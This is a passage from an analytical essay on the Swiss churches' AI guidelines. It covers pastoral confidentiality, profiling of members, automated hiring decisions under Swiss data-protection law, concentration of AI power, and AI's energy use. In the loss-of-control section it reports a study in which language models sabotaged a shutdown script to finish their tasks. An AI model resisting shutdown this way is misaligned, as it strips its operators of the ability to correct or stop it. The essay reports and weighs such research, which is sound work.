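The Augsburg order shows how a church could handle the first condition. According to fxneumann, the IT department and an AI officer there check systems against ethical, legal and technical requirements and list the acceptable ones. Staff may use freely available tools only after approval and only for purposes listed in a catalogue, which should cover the most common cases. A small free church has neither an IT department nor an AI officer, so in Switzerland a cantonal church, a diocese or the umbrella association would have to keep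 the list.

Consent is the weaker support because a hospital patient may agree to his chaplain's request out of politeness, or may not clearly understand it. He can also consent only for himself, although pastoral conversations often include details about other people. No list could allow Catholic priests to share what they hear in confession, because canon law forbids a confessor to betray a penitent for any reason.

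The total ban is easy for a volunteer to remember, even on a bad day, and a parishioner can rely on it without asking about contracts. Pastoral workers also lose little by it, since they seldom need a program to do their work well. These are good reasons to keep it as the general rule, but a deaf parishioner or an asylum seeker who needs a program to communicate would be unable to have the conversation at all. The ban would serve its purpose better if it allowed tools that someone needs in order to understand or be understood, provided that the person agrees and the system is approved.

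### More than their data

The phrase "more than their data" in the seventh guideline is about what others conclude from what they know about a person, and so about profiling. The point would hold even if no information ever leaked, so it differs from privacy, which is about who gets to know something. The Federal Act on Data Protection defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, for instance to predict their health, interests, reliability or behaviour.

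A free church might use membership software that scores how likely each member is to leave, based on attendance, donations and sign-ups for the summer camp. One member might get a high score because he missed ten Sundays while driving his mother to dialysis. If the elders then stop asking him to help with anything, he may still have a grievance, even though the church holds all these data lawfully and shows them to nobody outside.

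Profiling can also reveal private matters that no one has confided. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that an American company, Gloo, helped churches use consumer data to find people who might be going through a divorce or an addiction. A couple who had told no one about their marital problems could then receive an invitation to a course for marriages in trouble. The pastoral rule would not protect them, because it covers only what people confide.

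Christians have a particular reason to distrust such scores. A profile predicts what someone will do from their past behavior and that of similar people, but a church that preaches repentance and forgiveness believes people can change. The Catholic data protection authority in Bavaria, KDSZ Bayern, calls data protection a safeguard of human dignity and treats it as an ethical and pastoral task as well as a legal one. The Swiss signatories demand that technology not control people, which applies more directly to a score than to a leaked address.

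The phrase "more than" still allows data to be useful. A list of members who can no longer manage stairs lets a parish offer them a lift to church on Sunday, and a record of who has not been seen since Easter may prompt somebody to visit them. The elders could likewise treat the software's score as a reason to visit the man who missed ten Sundays and ask how he is, and then believe his answer over the score.

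## Who decides and who benefits

A free church that scores its members has power over them, and the company that supplies the software has some power over the church. Three of the guidelines concern this kind of power. The fourth, "It is not technology that writes history", attributes the course of events to people. The sixth, "Having a say must stay protected", is about the rights of people affected by a decision. The ninth, "Digital power needs limits and participation", is about those who control digital systems and what everyone else should get from them. The claims are independent, so someone who thinks nobody can stop AI may still want rejected job applicants to have a right of appeal.

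### Technological determinism

The fourth guideline contradicts technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt to the results. The economist Robert Heilbroner accepted this view with qualifications in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). One of his reasons was that inventors often make the same discovery independently at about the same time, so the next step seems to depend more on the state of knowledge than on anyone's choice. The refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which two rival companies published in the same month, fit this pattern.

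The political scientist Allan Dafoe makes a stronger argument for determinism in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He argues that economic and military competition pushes societies towards whatever makes them more powerful, whether or not anyone wants the result. Suppose two companies have each finished a new AI model and can either test it for six months or release it now. The invented scores below show how well one company does in each case.

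| | Rival tests | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 3 | 1 |
| Company releases now | 4 | 2 |

The company scores one point more by releasing now than by testing, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both release and score 2, although both would have scored 3 if both had tested. States that fear each other's weapons face a similar choice.

The same table shows how a law can help. If the law fines a company 2 points for skipping the tests, the company's scores in the bottom row fall to 2 and 0, and testing becomes the better choice in both columns. But the law has to cover all the competitors. Switzerland can set conditions for selling AI within its borders, but it cannot end a race between American and Chinese companies.

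Laws and public choices have changed technologies before. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out the refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer, and manufacturers found substitutes. Swiss voters imposed a moratorium on growing genetically modified crops in 2005, and parliament has repeatedly extended it, while farmers elsewhere grow such crops on about 200 million hectares. The canton of Graubünden banned cars from its roads in 1900, and its voters kept rejecting them until 1925. Speed limits, driving tests and seat belts also made cars less deadly.

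Cardinal Michael Czerny, who has coordinated the Vatican's new AI commission since May, also compares AI with road traffic and says AI lacks similar safeguards. In Kathpress' *Kardinal mahnt zu strengeren Regeln für Künstliche Intelligenz*, he calls it remarkable that the heads of the big AI companies are warning of the risks, and he can hardly think of a precedent, except perhaps some nuclear physicists. Those executives have kept building the technology, as one would expect from the table.

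Taken literally, the fourth guideline is therefore too strong, because inventions and competition limit what people can choose. The weaker claim that technology alone does not determine history has good historical support. It is also enough to show that a parish council cannot excuse itself from deciding about a chatbot by saying that AI is coming anyway.

### Handing decisions to superintelligent AI

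People could also give up their influence deliberately. In November 2026, leaders of the AI industry argued publicly over whether humanity should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task.

Axios reported on 25 November, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand such power to AI and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). He said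 AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic added that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

The case for handing decisions to AI is strongest where people agree on what counts as success. If a program misses fewer tumours than radiologists, a hospital that always prefers the radiologist's verdict will lose patients it could have saved. The case is weaker for deciding who should get the next donor kidney. A program may predict survival very well, but its predictions cannot settle how much a younger patient's prospects should count against an older patient's years of waiting.

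Amodei's distinction between tasks and government is useful, but delegating many tasks to AI over time can lead to something close to government by AI. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe this danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). If officials let AI draft every budget because its drafts are better, they may eventually know too little to reject one, even though nobody decided to give the AI power over spending. It therefore matters whether people can take a decision back and still know enough to make it themselves.

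The signatories' general test for technology is more relevant to this dispute than the fourth guideline. In Kathpress's summary, technology may not *entmündigen* people. The verb once meant placing an adult under legal guardianship. A society that let a superintelligent AI rule it for its own good would be placing itself under something much like guardianship, and a ward cannot simply dismiss the guardian. On this reading, the guidelines rule out permanent government by AI, however benevolent, but not self-driving cars.

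### Loss of control and weapons

People could also lose control of AI without choosing to hand over power. Researchers call it "loss of control" when an AI system pursues aims its operators do not want and they can no longer correct it or switch it off. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues found that several models sometimes sabotaged a script that would have switched them off before they finished their task. Nobody was in danger, since the experimenters had set up the situation and could end it at any time, but more capable systems might be harder to stop.

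None of the ten headline sentences mentions loss of control, and neither Kathpress nor Kenny reports an explanation that does. The fourth guideline comes closest, but as a statement of fact it depends on people staying in control, which is in doubt. It works better as a statement about responsibility, since the people who built and released an AI system would still have to answer for it if it escaped its operators. The "limits" in the ninth guideline could also include limits on how capable or independent a system may become, though "digital power" more naturally refers to companies and governments.

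Leaving out the risk of AI escaping human control is understandable in a text aimed chiefly at church leaders, since a parish cannot do much about it. The omission is harder to justify in a contribution to public debate, where AI companies' own executives are raising the subject.

The headline sentences do not mention weapons either, although other Christian bodies have taken a clear position. In June 2026, 226 signatories from non-governmental organisations, science and the technology industry called on states and companies to stop providing AI for the military "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Kathpress' *Genf* names the World Council of Churches among them. Both the EKS and the Christian Catholic Church belong to the World Council, though it cannot commit its members to a position. Pope Leo told AI scientists in October that decisions about life, freedom and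 the use of force must stay under human oversight, according to Catholic World News. The five could probably have agreed on a sentence about weapons.

The appeal's signatories want to prevent life-and-death decisions from being reduced to machine recommendations, with the human duty of care existing only on paper. An officer who has a few seconds to approve each target on a list is formally in charge, but in practice the program selects the targets. The same can happen in a personnel office, though less is at stake.

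### An algorithm that ranks job applicants

Suppose a care home run by a church foundation advertises an office job and receives 240 applications. A program scores each one, and the manager reads only the top 20. Ruth, who is 54 and spent six years looking after her father, comes 87th. The program has rejected her and 219 others, since no person has looked at their applications.

Article 21 of the Federal Act on Data Protection covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal consequences for a person or affect them considerably. The care home must tell Ruth about such a decision. If she asks, it must let her state her point of view and have a human review the decision. These duties do not apply if she expressly agreed to an automated decision, or if the decision concerns a contract with her and gives her what she wanted. A manager who deliberately fails to inform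 her can be fined up to 250,000 francs.

The notice helps Ruth only if it arrives while the job is still open, but Article 21 sets no deadline. It would have to tell her that a program made the selection and whom she can contact. The usual rejection letter, which says that the home has chosen other candidates, includes neither piece of information.

Article 25 gives Ruth a right to an explanation, because anyone who requests their data must also be told the logic behind an automated decision. An employer might reply that the program compares qualifications and experience, but Ruth couldn't use that answer. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed a better one, which is to give the smallest change that would have led to a different result. The home could tell Ruth that she would have come 11th without the six-year gap in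 her CV. She could then reply that she kept her father's accounts and dealt with his insurers during those years. If the program is a language model, the home should not just ask it for its reasons, because it can write a plausible reason for any score. Deleting the gap and scoring the application again would be more reliable.

An explanation can also reveal a rule that the public would reject. The Austrian employment service developed a model to estimate job seekers' chances of finding work and sort them into three groups for support. Doris Allhutter and colleagues analysed it in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (2020). The published formula deducted 0.14 points for being a woman and another 0.15 for care duties, which it counted only for women. A mother whose record would give a man a 70% chance of finding work therefore gets about 64%, which moves her from the top group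 to the middle one. This might have helped her, because the service planned to spend most on the middle group. But the same deductions could push another mother into the bottom group, where she would lose access to expensive courses. The Austrian data protection authority halted the national launch in August 2020.

### What a human review needs

Human review is the hardest of these rights to put into practice, because reviewers often accept the machine's result. From 2014, a program in Poland sorted unemployed people into categories. Officials changed its result in fewer than one case in a hundred, as Jędrzej Niklas and colleagues report in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015). For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates using AI recommendations that were sometimes racially biased. When the bias was severe, participants followed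 it in up to 90% of cases.

*Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (2009) describes a randomised trial in which Stefanie Behncke and colleagues gave half of the caseworkers in several Swiss employment offices a program that predicted which course would help each client most. The caseworkers remained free to decide, and they largely ignored the program. Having a person in the process therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will correct a program's mistakes or use its good advice.

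The care home's reviewer should read Ruth's application before seeing her score, and needs the authority to invite her to an interview. If 22 of the 220 rejected applicants asked for a review and each review took ten minutes, the work would take less than four hours. The home should also have someone read a random sample of low-scoring applications, because most people treated unfairly will never ask for a review.

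Employers can get around Article 21 by having a manager glance at the list and approve it, since the decision then no longer looks fully automated. The article does not define how much human judgement is enough. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on the score to grant or refuse credit. The ruling does not bind Swiss courts, but the same reasoning would protect Ruth from a manager who only clicks "approve".

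The Confederation has committed its own offices to somewhat more. Federal bodies must label automated decisions as such, and the *Guidelines on AI* that the Federal Council adopted in November 2020 include traceability, explainability and liability. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Artificial intelligence* encourages federal staff to use AI responsibly but holds people responsible for whatever the AI generates. But the cantons run the regional employment offices, so cantonal law largely determines what an unemployed person can demand of them.

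### The German bishops' demand

Swiss law allows an algorithm to reject an applicant as long as she can object. The German Catholic bishops went further in September, when their chairman, Heiner Wilmer, said that algorithms must not decide on access to work, education or medical treatment, according to Kathpress. He also said that people must always be able to understand and correct AI decisions.

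A ban would spare Ruth the effort of objecting, but it would not necessarily get her a fairer decision. *Monitoring Hiring Discrimination through Online Recruitment Platforms* (2021), by Dominik Hangartner, Daniel Kopp and Michael Siegenthaler, found that recruiters using the Swiss public employment service's online platform contacted people from immigrant and ethnic minority groups 4% to 19% less often than otherwise similar Swiss candidates. An employer can test a program for such bias by changing only the name on a thousand applications, which would be impractical with a human manager. But a widely used program can reject the same person at fifty workplaces, while a biased manager affects only one.

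The bishops' second demand, that people can understand and correct decisions, is therefore more important than the ban. A care home might reasonably let a program sort applications if it tests the program regularly and has a person read every application before rejecting it. Reading 240 applications at three minutes each would take twelve hours, which is not long for hiring someone who may stay for ten years.

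*Mitbestimmung*, the German word in the sixth guideline, suggests more than a right to object. Ruth can contest her score, but neither she nor the home's staff had a say in whether the home bought the program. Swiss employees have a right to be consulted on matters such as workplace health and mass redundancies, but few rights concerning the choice of software. A church employer can consult its staff before buying software without waiting for a law to require it. The word "stay" in the guideline is optimistic, because it implies that people already have a say.

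### Who controls computing power and models

Frank Bangerter, the Christian Catholic bishop, gives the clearest statement of the ninth guideline. "AI must not benefit only those who hold power anyway", he said according to Kathpress, adding that technical progress is good only if it serves everyone. He presumably means that nobody should be shut out of the benefits of AI or made worse off for someone else's benefit. Taken literally, his standard would condemn a better hearing aid, because it serves only people with hearing loss.

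OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). Such wide use partly answers the German bishops' worry that only a rich elite might have access to AI, although the best models cost money.

Control of AI is far more concentrated than its use. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues examined 500 large AI computing systems and estimated that the United States had about 75% of their combined performance and China 15%. Companies' share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, mainly at the expense of governments and universities. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, with 946 megawatts of computing equipment. Alps, the Swiss national supercomputer in Lugano, draws about 7 megawatts.

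Few organisations can pay for machines on this scale. Anthropic alone had about $895 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). That is several times what the Swiss Confederation spends in a year. The strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. As of 3 December, the leading open-weight model (one that anyone can download) was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

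In Kathpress' *KI-Berater des Papstes*, Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who advises Pope Leo on AI, uses the example of a telephone to explain why buying a product does not bring control over it. The owner has bought the device but only licensed its software, so the manufacturer can still dictate how he uses it. Benanti says that "we are all part of the game" but that others set its rules. A parish that builds its administration around a chatbot is likewise subject to the provider's decisions, such as doubling the price.

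The churches largely agree about the danger. Cardinal Marx said in Fulda that some technology bosses believe democracy has had its day and that elites supported by AI should rule instead, and he wants the United Nations and a strong Europe to counter the companies' power (Kathpress). Pope Leo discusses digital power in *Magnifica Humanitas*, in a chapter titled "Technology and dominion" in the Vatican's German edition. The Lucerne ethicist Peter Kirchschläger accuses technology corporations of "ethicswashing", or using talk about ethics to improve their image, and criticises the lack of regulation based on human rights (Kathpress). By this standard, the ninth guideline does not specify clearly enough who should set the limits. A company can endorse it without changing anything, whereas competition authorities can block mergers and legislators can make companies liable for damage or require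 tests before release.

### Apertus and a public share in AI

Participation can mean using AI, understanding how it works, or influencing what it becomes. The Swiss language model Apertus (Latin for "open") is an attempt at all three. Its developers used the Alps supercomputer to train two versions, one with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) and one with 70 billion. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text, in more than 1,000 languages. About 40% of the material was in languages other than English, including Swiss German and Romansh.

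Most companies that offer open-weight models publish the finished model but not the data it learned from. The Apertus team also released the code, the training methods and the means to reconstruct the data. It excluded websites from the training data if their operators had objected to AI training. An outside researcher can therefore check whether a particular text was in the data, and a Romansh-speaking parish could have someone adapt the model to its own hymns and prayers. The team also drafted a "Swiss AI Charter" for how the model should handle controversial topics and asked a small sample of residents about its principles. The survey is a start, but it gives people less influence than a vote because the draft was already finished.

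Apertus cannot match the leading commercial models, and its developers are unlikely to close the gap because their computer draws less than a hundredth of the power of Colossus 2. The gap matters a good deal to anyone who wants AI to do research, though little for translating a parish notice. But developing Apertus also gives Switzerland people who know how to build such a model and can advise the government without working for the companies it may want to regulate.

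Open models also reveal a tension within the ninth guideline. Releasing a model openly widens participation in AI, but it makes limits harder to enforce, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. This risk is small for a model of Apertus' strength, but if a model could help someone attack a hospital's computers, the signatories would have to say whether limits or participation come first.

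### Jobs exposed to AI

For many people, how much they benefit from AI depends above all on what it does to their jobs. In October 2025, the KOF Swiss Economic Institute at ETH Zurich published a comparison of occupations with high exposure to AI, such as programming, and less exposed ones. A highly exposed occupation is one in which AI could do many of the tasks, whether or not it already does. Since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the number of registered job seekers had risen by up to 27% more in the highly exposed occupations.

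The timing suggests that AI contributed, but other events in the same months could have had a similar effect. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. UBS took over Credit Suisse in 2023 and then cut thousands of office jobs, many of them exposed to AI. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found a much smaller effect in Denmark, another small and rich European economy. They linked surveys on chatbot use with official records of pay and working hours in 11 exposed occupations, and ruled out average effects larger than 1% two years after ChatGPT appeared.

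Both results can be right, because the Danish study followed workers who mostly had jobs, while the Swiss one counted people looking for work. A company that stops hiring junior programmers harms applicants without reducing anyone's pay. Both studies describe the AI of 2025 or earlier, and models can now do much longer tasks on their own.

If the Swiss pattern continues, programmers will be among the first to lose out, while cleaners' jobs are much less exposed. A bishop who speaks of those left behind probably doesn't have programmers in mind, since they earn well and usually have qualifications they can use elsewhere. But young graduates who cannot find a first job may still need help, and parishes that run advice sessions for unemployed people should expect to see more of them.

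Others benefit little, although their work made the models possible. TIME reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and abuse so that OpenAI could make ChatGPT safer. In Fulda, the German bishops mentioned inhumane working conditions. The Swiss headline sentences do not, but Bangerter's standard that progress should serve everyone clearly covers these workers. The churches' aid agencies already work in countries where companies recruit them.

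### Where Swiss legislation stands

Switzerland has no general AI law and does not plan one. The government applies existing laws to AI and wants to amend them sector by sector, an approach that Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) describes as technology-neutral. It plans cross-sector rules only where fundamental rights are at stake, for instance in data protection (ANLBS AI Working Group, 2026). Companies are also supposed to contribute through voluntary self-declarations and industry solutions. The EU has instead chosen a broad AI Act, and its Catholic bishops want the EU to lead the way in regulation (Kathpress' *EU-Bischofskommission*).

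The main international commitment is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe is separate from the EU, has 46 member states including Switzerland, and runs the European Court of Human Rights. Its convention requires states to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, and to make sure people can challenge decisions that seriously affect them. Switzerland signed the convention in March 2025 but had not ratified it by early December 2026, so it did not yet bind the country. The Federal Department of Justice and Police had until the end of December to submit a draft law for consultation.

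Even after ratification, the convention would leave gaps. It binds public authorities and companies acting for them, but lets each state decide how to deal with other private companies, so it may make no difference to Ruth's care home. It also exempts national defence, which excludes most military AI. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Switzerland joined 85 other countries and two international organisations in a declaration for safe and trustworthy AI, but Swissinfo's *Dozens of countries call for ‘safe, reliable and robust AI’* notes that it contains no concrete commitments.

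Anyone in Switzerland, including a parish or a single citizen, may comment on the draft during the consultation. The churches could use it to demand a deadline for the notice under Article 21, or a definition of how much human judgement a decision must involve to no longer count as fully automated. After the consultation, the Federal Council will revise the draft and send it to parliament. Opponents of a new law can then force a popular vote with 50,000 signatures.

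## The environmental cost of using AI

The data centres that give a few companies so much control over AI also need electricity, water and metals. The eighth guideline, "Ecological responsibility also applies to the digital", addresses this use of resources. The word "also" implies that churches already accept ecological responsibility for their buildings and travel and should extend it to their software. How much attention a parish should give to AI depends on how much electricity, water and metal it uses.

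The headline contains no religious term, whereas the Landeskirche Hannovers heads its own rule "Bewahrung der Schöpfung" (care for creation) and places it among the specifically Christian ones. In the Swiss text, the religious idea appears in the general test for technology, which Kathpress reports using the word *Mitwelt*. The usual German word for the environment is *Umwelt*, the world around us. *Mitwelt* means the world alongside us, which suggests that animals and plants are fellow creatures.

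The guidelines require technology to serve the well-being of people and of this shared world. It makes more sense to read this as weighing benefits to people against harm to other creatures than as requiring every use to benefit both. Under the literal reading, a program that translates a parish notice would fail, because the translation does nothing for other creatures. To weigh benefit against harm, a parish needs to know how large the harm is.

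### Where the burden arises

The Vatican document *Antiqua et nova* warns that the term "cloud" makes computing sound detached from the physical world, although it relies on machines, cables and energy. The environmental burden begins with making the chips, as miners extract the metals and factories etch the circuits in hundreds of steps that use electricity, chemicals and highly purified water. Google estimates that the electricity its AI chips use in operation causes more than 70% of their lifetime emissions. Cleaner electricity would lower total emissions and raise the share that comes from manufacturing.

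Training a model takes a lot of energy before anyone uses it. Meta reported 30.8 million chip-hours for the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on chips that draw up to 700 watts. That comes to about 22 million kilowatt-hours, roughly what 4,800 Swiss households use in a year, and the newest models probably need far more. This energy is spread over all the requests a model answers. If a model answered a billion requests a day for a year, training would add only 0.06 watt-hours to each, but it would add much more per request if few people used the model.

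A model generates its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips must run calculations that use all or part of the model's parameters. A long answer therefore takes more energy than a short one, and a large model usually takes more than a small one. Many recent models also write out long chains of reasoning before they reply, which can multiply the number of tokens even if the reply the user sees is short.

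Nearly all this electricity turns into heat. Many data centres remove it by evaporating water, which saves electricity but can strain water supplies in dry regions. Others use closed circuits or a nearby body of water. The Swiss supercomputer Alps uses cold water from Lake Lugano.

### Data centres in the world and in Switzerland

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (485 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). That is more than eight times what Switzerland uses, but less than 2% of the world's consumption. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion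 In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026).

Data centres' share of electricity use varies widely from place to place. In Ireland, they used 22% of metered electricity in 2024. In Switzerland, a study for the Federal Office of Energy put their consumption at 2.1 terawatt-hours in 2019, or 3.6% of the total. Adrian Altenburger of the Lucerne University of Applied Sciences and Arts estimated the Swiss share at 6% to 8% in 2025 and thought it could reach 15% by 2030. These figures include banking, video streaming and ordinary data storage as well as AI. They are also a poor guide to the footprint of a Swiss parish, because its requests may go to a data centre in Ireland or Virginia.

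### Energy and water per request

Cooper Elsworth and colleagues at Google published one of the most detailed measurements of AI's electricity and water use in *Measuring the Environmental Impact of Delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025). The median text request to the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops. AI chips accounted for 58% of the electricity, ordinary processors and memory for 25%, machines on standby for 10%, and cooling and other overheads for 8%. Counting only the active AI chips would have given 0.10 watt-hours, so two companies could accurately report very different figures for the same service.

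Sam Altman gave a similar figure for ChatGPT in June 2025, 0.34 watt-hours for an average request, but did not explain what it included. The French company Mistral reported much higher water use in *Our Contribution to a Global Environmental Standard for AI* (2025). It estimated that a 400-token answer, about a page of text, uses 45 millilitres of water and emits 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent. Google reported 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent for its own request. Much of the gap comes from what each company counted. Google included only water used in its data centres, while Mistral's life-cycle assessment also covered water used earlier in the supply chain. Google also lowered its carbon figure to account for the clean electricity it buys through contracts. At the average emissions of the American grid, its request would cause about three times as much carbon dioxide.

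### A parish office with ten staff

If ten parish employees each make 50 text requests a day on 220 working days, they make 110,000 requests a year. At 0.24 watt-hours each, these requests use 26 kilowatt-hours, about the energy in the petrol a car burns over 50 kilometres. They also use 29 litres of water based on Google's figure, or about 5,000 litres based on Mistral's.

An old stone church might burn 5,000 litres of heating oil a year. At about 10 kilowatt-hours per litre, that is 50,000 kilowatt-hours, nearly 1,900 times as much energy as the office's AI requests use in a year.

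The result for AI is probably too low, because 0.24 watt-hours is a median. The total should be calculated from the average, which a few very large requests can raise considerably. In *How Much Energy Does ChatGPT Use?* (2025), Josh You of the research group Epoch AI estimated that a request with about 200 pages of text attached could use 40 watt-hours. If one in 50 of the parish's requests were this large, those 2,200 requests would add 88 kilowatt-hours and bring the total to 114.

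Energy use rises more with video and agents. James O'Donnell and Casey Crownhart report in *We Did the Math on AI's Energy Footprint* (2025) that an open video model used about 944 watt-hours to generate a five-second clip. In *Electricity Use of AI Coding Agents* (2026), Simon Couch, a software developer, estimates that his own AI coding agent used about 41 watt-hours in a median session, and that a typical working day, on which he ran several agents, used about 1,300. Both sources are rough guides to current products, but they show that energy use depends heavily on the task.

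| What the ten employees do | Energy each time | Times a year | Total in kilowatt-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 text requests each per day | 0.24 Wh | 110,000 | 26 |
| Two agent sessions each per day | 41 Wh | 4,400 | 180 |
| One five-second video each per week | 944 Wh | 440 | 415 |
| A full day of agent work each, every day | 1,300 Wh | 2,200 | 2,860 |
| Heating the church with oil | | | 50,000 |

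Few parish secretaries work like a software developer today, but agents now handle much longer office tasks than they did a year ago, so the fourth row may become less far-fetched. AI's share also grows when a church switches to cleaner heating. A heat pump could warm the same building with about 17,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. The text requests would still use a negligible amount in comparison, but the full days of agent work would use a sixth as much.

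### Whether small uses matter

For ordinary text requests, the calculation supports the view that individual use is trivial. Lowering the church temperature by one degree would save the parish about 6% of its heating energy, by the usual rule of thumb. That is 3,000 kilowatt-hours, enough for more than a century of text requests. A council with little time for environmental questions should therefore spend it on heating.

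Even taken together, requests to ChatGPT use a small share of the electricity that data centres consume. This answers the usual reply that a billion people can each call their own use negligible. *Sustainable Energy – Without the Hot Air* (2009), by the physicist David MacKay, answers a similar argument by pointing out that if everyone does a little, the total achievement is also little. In July 2025, OpenAI said that users sent 2.5 billion requests a day. At Altman's figure of 0.34 watt-hours per request, that makes 0.31 terawatt-hours a year, less than a thousandth of what the world's data centres used, so the IEA's curve would have looked almost the same without those requests.

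The argument that many small uses add up is stronger for the kinds of use that are growing. Google says it cut the energy used by a median request by a factor of 33 in a year, yet its data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023. When a service becomes cheaper to run, companies can add it to more products, such as every web search and email, and let it work for hours instead of seconds. A parish contributes to this growth mostly through features that nobody in the office chose, like automatic summaries of incoming messages.

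Buyers can also influence suppliers even if they use little electricity themselves. A single parish that uses 26 kilowatt-hours has no bargaining power, but a cantonal church or diocese that buys licences for hundreds of offices has a little. Churches that buy together with hospitals and schools could make an environmental report a condition of the contract. The provider might then disclose more or change its practices for all its customers, so the benefit could far exceed the churches' own consumption.

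The eighth guideline gives a parish no reason to ration useful text requests. It is more relevant to decisions about video, unattended agents and purchasing. In the public debate, it supports demands that data centres report their consumption and pay for the power lines they need.

### Württemberg's ecological guidelines

In Germany, the Evangelische Landeskirche in Württemberg (2025), a Protestant regional church with about 1.72 million members, has also issued guidelines. Published on 13 August 2025, they are for "an ecologically sustainable digital strategy" that covers data processing in general as well as AI. The church's environmental council, which advises the church leadership and the synod, drafted them. It considered AI's high consumption of energy and resources, and also how AI could help reduce consumption.

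This second topic is missing from the Swiss headline but may be more rewarding for a parish. A heating control that learns how quickly the nave warms up can start the boiler later before a Sunday service. If it saved 2% of the oil, or 1,000 kilowatt-hours, that would equal the energy used by the office's text requests over 38 years. Such a control needs only a small statistical model, not a chatbot, and someone still has to make sure the air does not dry out the organ.

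On the same day, the church released a general AI guideline that urges all employees to use AI in their everyday work, though the training it promises also covers environmental effects. The two documents are compatible as long as employees mostly use AI for short texts, but they would conflict if thousands of employees began delegating whole days of work to AI agents.

Württemberg also has an older and stricter standard. The short version of its guidelines on creation commits the church to using natural resources only as far as necessary. The Swiss test requires a technology to do good. An animated clip of the church bells for the parish website might pass the Swiss test by cheering someone up, but it would be hard to call necessary. A strict necessity test would also rule out flowers on the altar, so a parish does better to apply it only to large uses.

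The church's other environmental rules fit the parish calculation well. Its *Kirchliches Gesetz über Allgemeine Bestimmungen zum Klimaschutz* (2022), a church law on climate protection, derives a lasting duty to cultivate and preserve creation from the belief that God gave it as the basis of all life. The means it names include renovating buildings, climate-friendly travel and purchasing. AI belongs under purchasing, and the calculation suggests that it should be a much lower priority than the buildings.

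### What a church could do

Choosing a smaller model is the easiest step. O'Donnell and Crownhart report that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters used about 0.03 watt-hours per answer, while one with 405 billion used about 1.9 watt-hours, some 60 times as much. A small model can shorten a notice or correct its spelling. A large one may be worth the electricity for a difficult legal question, especially if the small one needs five attempts.

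Running a model on the parish's own computer helps with confidentiality but does not necessarily save energy. A computer that draws 100 watts and takes ten seconds to answer uses 0.28 watt-hours, slightly more than Google's median. Buying new machines for the purpose would be far worse. Making a laptop emits roughly 200 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so replacing ten early adds about two tonnes, while a year of the office's text requests emits 3 kilograms by Google's figures and 125 by Mistral's.

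When a church office negotiates a contract, it can ask the provider for both the average and the median energy per request, and whether these figures include standby machines and cooling. It should also ask where the data centres are and what their emissions would be without counting certificates for clean electricity bought elsewhere. If a provider refuses to answer, an office comparing two similar products can treat the refusal as a reason to prefer the other one.

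Many churches already have a place to record the answers. The Evangelischer Oberkirchenrat Stuttgart, Württemberg's central church office, has run its environmental management under EMAS since 2002 (*Umwelterklärung 2025*, 2025). EMAS is a European scheme in which organisations measure their consumption, set targets and have an outside expert check the results. For parishes, the church promotes the "Grüner Gockel" (green rooster), whose Swiss counterpart is the "Grüner Güggel". A parish in such a scheme could estimate once a year how much electricity its AI use takes, based on the number of text requests, videos and agent sessions. As long as the estimate stays below 1% of the parish's electricity consumption, measuring it more precisely would waste the volunteers' time.

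## From guidelines to church practice

An annual estimate of AI's electricity use, a label on machine translations or a ban on pasting confidential information into AI tools only helps if somebody in the parish takes responsibility for it. The ten headline sentences don't assign any tasks, though in the last one, "We, the Swiss churches, shape the AI revolution together", the signatories at least say that they will act themselves.

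### What the churches promise

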